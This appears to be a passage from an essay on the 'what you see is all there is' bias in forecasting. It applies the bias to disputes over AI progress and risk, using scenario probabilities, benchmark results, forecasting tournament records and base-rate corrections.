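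Practice seems to have done little to improve calibration. Forecasters in their third year were no better calibrated than those in their first, despite receiving regular scores. Moore and colleagues contradict themselves on whether calibration improved within a single year. They do show that forecasters' accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate as a question's closing date approached, whereas the confidence of Oskamp's psychologists rose faster than their accuracy. The tournament forecasters knew they would be scored, which may explain part of the difference.

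Neither study shows that WYSIATI itself causes forecasting errors, or that correcting for it on its own makes forecasters more skilled. Walters and colleagues tested a prompt about missing information on its own, but they used trivia questions. Moore and colleagues tested training on real forecasts, but the training combined the outside view, averaging several opinions, statistical models, and warnings about overconfidence and other biases, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which part helped. Every forecaster in their study, trained or not, also had to give a probability for each possible outcome, which may have made it harder to settle on a single story.

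Some readers of *Superforecasting* have gone further. Scattered Thoughts' *Why are some experts good at making predictions* (2016), for example, treats escaping from "what-you-see-is-all-there-is" as a theme of the whole book. Tetlock and Gardner found that the strongest predictor of a forecaster's performance was commitment to updating and self-improvement, which was about three times as strong a predictor as intelligence. This commitment could help in many ways besides making people notice missing evidence. Commoncog describes later research on the project's data that attributes only about a quarter of the improvement from the project's interventions to avoiding cognitive biases of any kind, so allowing for missing evidence could account for only part of that quarter.

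## The charge of WYSIATI in disputes over AI predictions

Forecasts about AI are more open than most to the charge of WYSIATI because they concern systems that nobody has built yet. Few people in these disputes use Kahneman's term, but many make the same argument in other words. One example is an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong whose title begins *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, where "takeoff" means a period of very fast improvement in AI. The rest of the title predicts that the missing feature will look obvious in hindsight, which would make it what Walters and colleagues call a retrievable unknown. Such a feature could speed AI up or hold it back, so the charge can be made against both alarmed and sceptical forecasters.

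### Detailed scenarios

In an invented example, a forecaster describes a catastrophe in six steps, starting with AI taking over AI research and ending with people losing control of it. Each step has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, so the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Adding a seventh step at 80% lowers it to about 21%, yet may make the story more convincing by explaining how the earlier steps lead to the loss of control. Kahneman and Tversky called rating a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts the conjunction fallacy.

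The forecaster chose the 80% figures while considering the obstacles listed, so they don't account for an unlisted one, such as a chip shortage or a new law. If allowing for such obstacles would cut each step to 70%, the probability of the whole six-step story would fall to about 12%.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, suspects that AI experts fall into WYSIATI when they think about self-driving cars. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he discusses his forecast of the share of US ride-hailing trips that autonomous vehicles will provide in 2027. The institute put the same question to a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. The share was 0.27% in late 2024. Mayland assumed that it would double every year, which gives 2.2% for 2027, while the experts' median was 7.3%. He thinks he gave more weight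 to regulators and physical barriers, since companies have to expand city by city, though he calls this speculation.

The best-known scenario about AI is probably *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published in 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The charge of WYSIATI fits its authors less well than it fits those readers who came away sure of 2027, because they mistook a coherent story for a confident forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that its authors "cannot confidently predict a specific year" and corrects press articles that implied otherwise.

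Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps is also a limited objection, because it gives the probability of only that scenario, and many others may lead to the same outcome. If there are five independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one occurring is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A critic who discredits one scenario and concludes that the outcome is unlikely has ignored the routes that nobody has described.

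Defenders of scenarios also reply that writing one helps people notice what they have left out. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* gives the example of Covid. People who thought about the epidemic in terms of doubling times could easily miss the "control system", people's tendency to become more careful as cases rise and to relax as cases fall. Someone writing a detailed account of how Covid would affect a particular country would be more likely to think of it, because the characters in the account would have to react to the news.

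This seems right, and it resembles the case for a premortem. But the essay presents it as a guess, and a scenario that brings up one missing factor may still leave its author too confident about the rest. A forecaster could get the benefit with less risk by using scenarios to find relevant factors and then estimating the probability separately, preferably after writing a second scenario with a different ending.

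### Judging AI by the current system

Sceptics face the charge of judging AI by whatever system is in front of them. Such judgments can quickly go out of date. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) presented 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects, and the best model tested on the full set got 8.0% right. Less than two years later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The later model could use tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who had concluded from the first score that AI would long remain far below expert level on such questions was wrong.

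The 8% was also a poor measure of what AI could do at the time. Contributors had to try their questions on leading models first, and a question reached human reviewers only if the models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and the final set came from those. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design". Reading 8% as the share of expert questions that AI could answer was therefore selection neglect.

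A careful reader could have avoided both mistakes, because the paper describes the filter and points out how fast models had mastered earlier benchmarks. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. That date may have been slightly too early, since *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the record in one evaluator's tests was 53% in mid-2026. Phan and colleagues also warned that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers but not, on its own, an ability to do research.

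A commenter on *A Bear Case*, a set of AI predictions on LessWrong, describes two reactions to early language models. Many people dismissed the models for making the reasoning mistakes of a three-year-old, while people on LessWrong were amazed that machines had already got far enough to make such mistakes. Both groups had seen the same systems, but the commenter says the first group didn't know how hard language and common sense had been for computers, or how reliably models improve when developers add data and computing power. This is a strong form of the WYSIATI charge because it identifies what the sceptics were missing and why it should have made them expect more progress.

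### The record of past forecasts

Examples like these are easy to pick after the event. A 2022 tournament is a fairer test, because 169 subject experts and superforecasters put probabilities on AI progress in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the first results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table gives the average probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

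| Outcome | Superforecasters (%) | Subject experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But all four depended on progress in language models, so the result is closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. The superforecasters also did worse than the experts.

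These people may have judged AI by the models of 2022, but we can't tell that from their probabilities alone. The same tournament also produced errors in the other direction. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. One could blame WYSIATI here too, by saying that the forecasters had read about ambitious plans and hadn't thought of the obstacles. Because WYSIATI can explain underestimates and overestimates equally well, neither kind of error is much evidence for it.

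Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series of reviews, found that most of the predictions it checked about 2025 expected too much of AI. The reviewer warns of a selection effect, because people who make bold predictions about the near future tend to expect the most from it. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in a separate survey of forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

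Another check is to ask the same people again later. Forecasters who have properly allowed for missing evidence will still change their minds, but they shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how the expectations of the institute's panel changed over nine months. On a scale of AI's impact by 2040, where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10, the superforecasters' average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

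A single rise could be an honest response to surprising news, and among individual panelists, 15% raised their forecast by more than one point while 11% lowered it by more than one point. Several more rises in a row would be harder to excuse, because they would suggest that panelists kept waiting to see progress before forecasting it, even though they already had reason to expect it. The students in the jury study made a similar mistake when they consistently failed to allow for the lawyer they hadn't heard.

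### What a correction does to both sides

A forecaster who accepts the charge might respond by moving partway towards the outside view. One simple way to do this is to take a weighted average:

corrected forecast = (1 − w) × own forecast + w × base rate

where w is the weight on the base rate. The following figures are invented. One forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI will transform the economy within ten years, and another gives 2%. Both accept a base rate of 20% and give it a weight of 0.4. The first forecast becomes 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62%, and the second becomes 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2%.

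The alarmed forecaster has moved 28 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the sceptic. But the sceptic has made the larger relative change, because going from 2% to 9.2% more than quadruples the estimate. If the event were a catastrophe, the sceptic's change could matter more in practice, since a government that would ignore a 2% risk might well act on a 9% one. People who cite WYSIATI to calm others may not expect this effect.

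The forecasters are still 53 points apart, and they now have two new things to argue about. The first is the base rate. Someone who compares AI with past inventions that enthusiasts expected to transform the economy within a decade might choose 5%, which would bring the forecasts down to 56% and 3.2%. Someone who counts only technologies that had attracted enormous investment might choose a much higher figure. The tournament results are a reason to be careful with base rates. If the superforecasters started from base rates in 2022, as they usually do, those rates came from a slower period and didn't prevent their errors.

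The second is the weight. A higher weight brings the two forecasts closer together, whatever the base rate. With a weight of 0.8 and a base rate of 20%, they become 34% and 16.4%. The weight should depend on how much important evidence the forecasters are missing, which they can't see. Each can also claim to know enough about AI to justify a low weight.

### When the charge has force

The charge is most useful when the person making it names the missing evidence and says which way that evidence points. Mayland's second example shows how this can work. The panel had to estimate the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by certain dates. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for solving each of these seven famous mathematics problems.

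Mayland read the institute's rules and found that it doesn't recognise a solution until at least two years after publication. That made a yes by 2027 almost impossible, so he gave it 2%. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland pointed out that a forecaster who had never seen that statement would probably approach the question very differently.

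AI solved one of the problems in September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, only a few months later than Hassabis had suggested. Under the two-year rule, the institute can't recognise the solution until late 2028. Both pieces of evidence turned out to matter, Hassabis's statement as a reason for a higher forecast and the rule as a reason for a lower one. Other panelists could have looked up either and changed their numbers, or explained why it didn't persuade them. Some may have known about the statement and discounted it as hype, in which case they hadn't overlooked it and only disagreed with Mayland about how far to trust it.

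Telling a forecaster "You're only going by what you can see" doesn't identify any evidence they have missed. It applies equally to the person who says 90%, the person who says 2%, and the critic, since none of them has seen the future. At most it is a reason for everyone to be less sure, and on a yes-or-no question it isn't obvious how they should adjust their forecasts. Moving towards 50% would make the sceptic who says 2% far more worried about AI, while moving towards a base rate reopens the argument over which one to use. A critic who can't name any missing evidence can still ask the forecaster to list some, as in "consider the unknowns", but this request doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

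Even an accurate charge of WYSIATI is about how someone reached a forecast, and people can reach true conclusions from poor evidence. A sceptic who dismissed AI after one conversation with a chatbot might still be right that no catastrophe is coming. Forecasters' track records so far don't help much either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on the long-term risks to humanity. Forecasters who underestimated AI's benchmark scores have lost some credibility on benchmarks, but their errors are little evidence that they are wrong about extinction.
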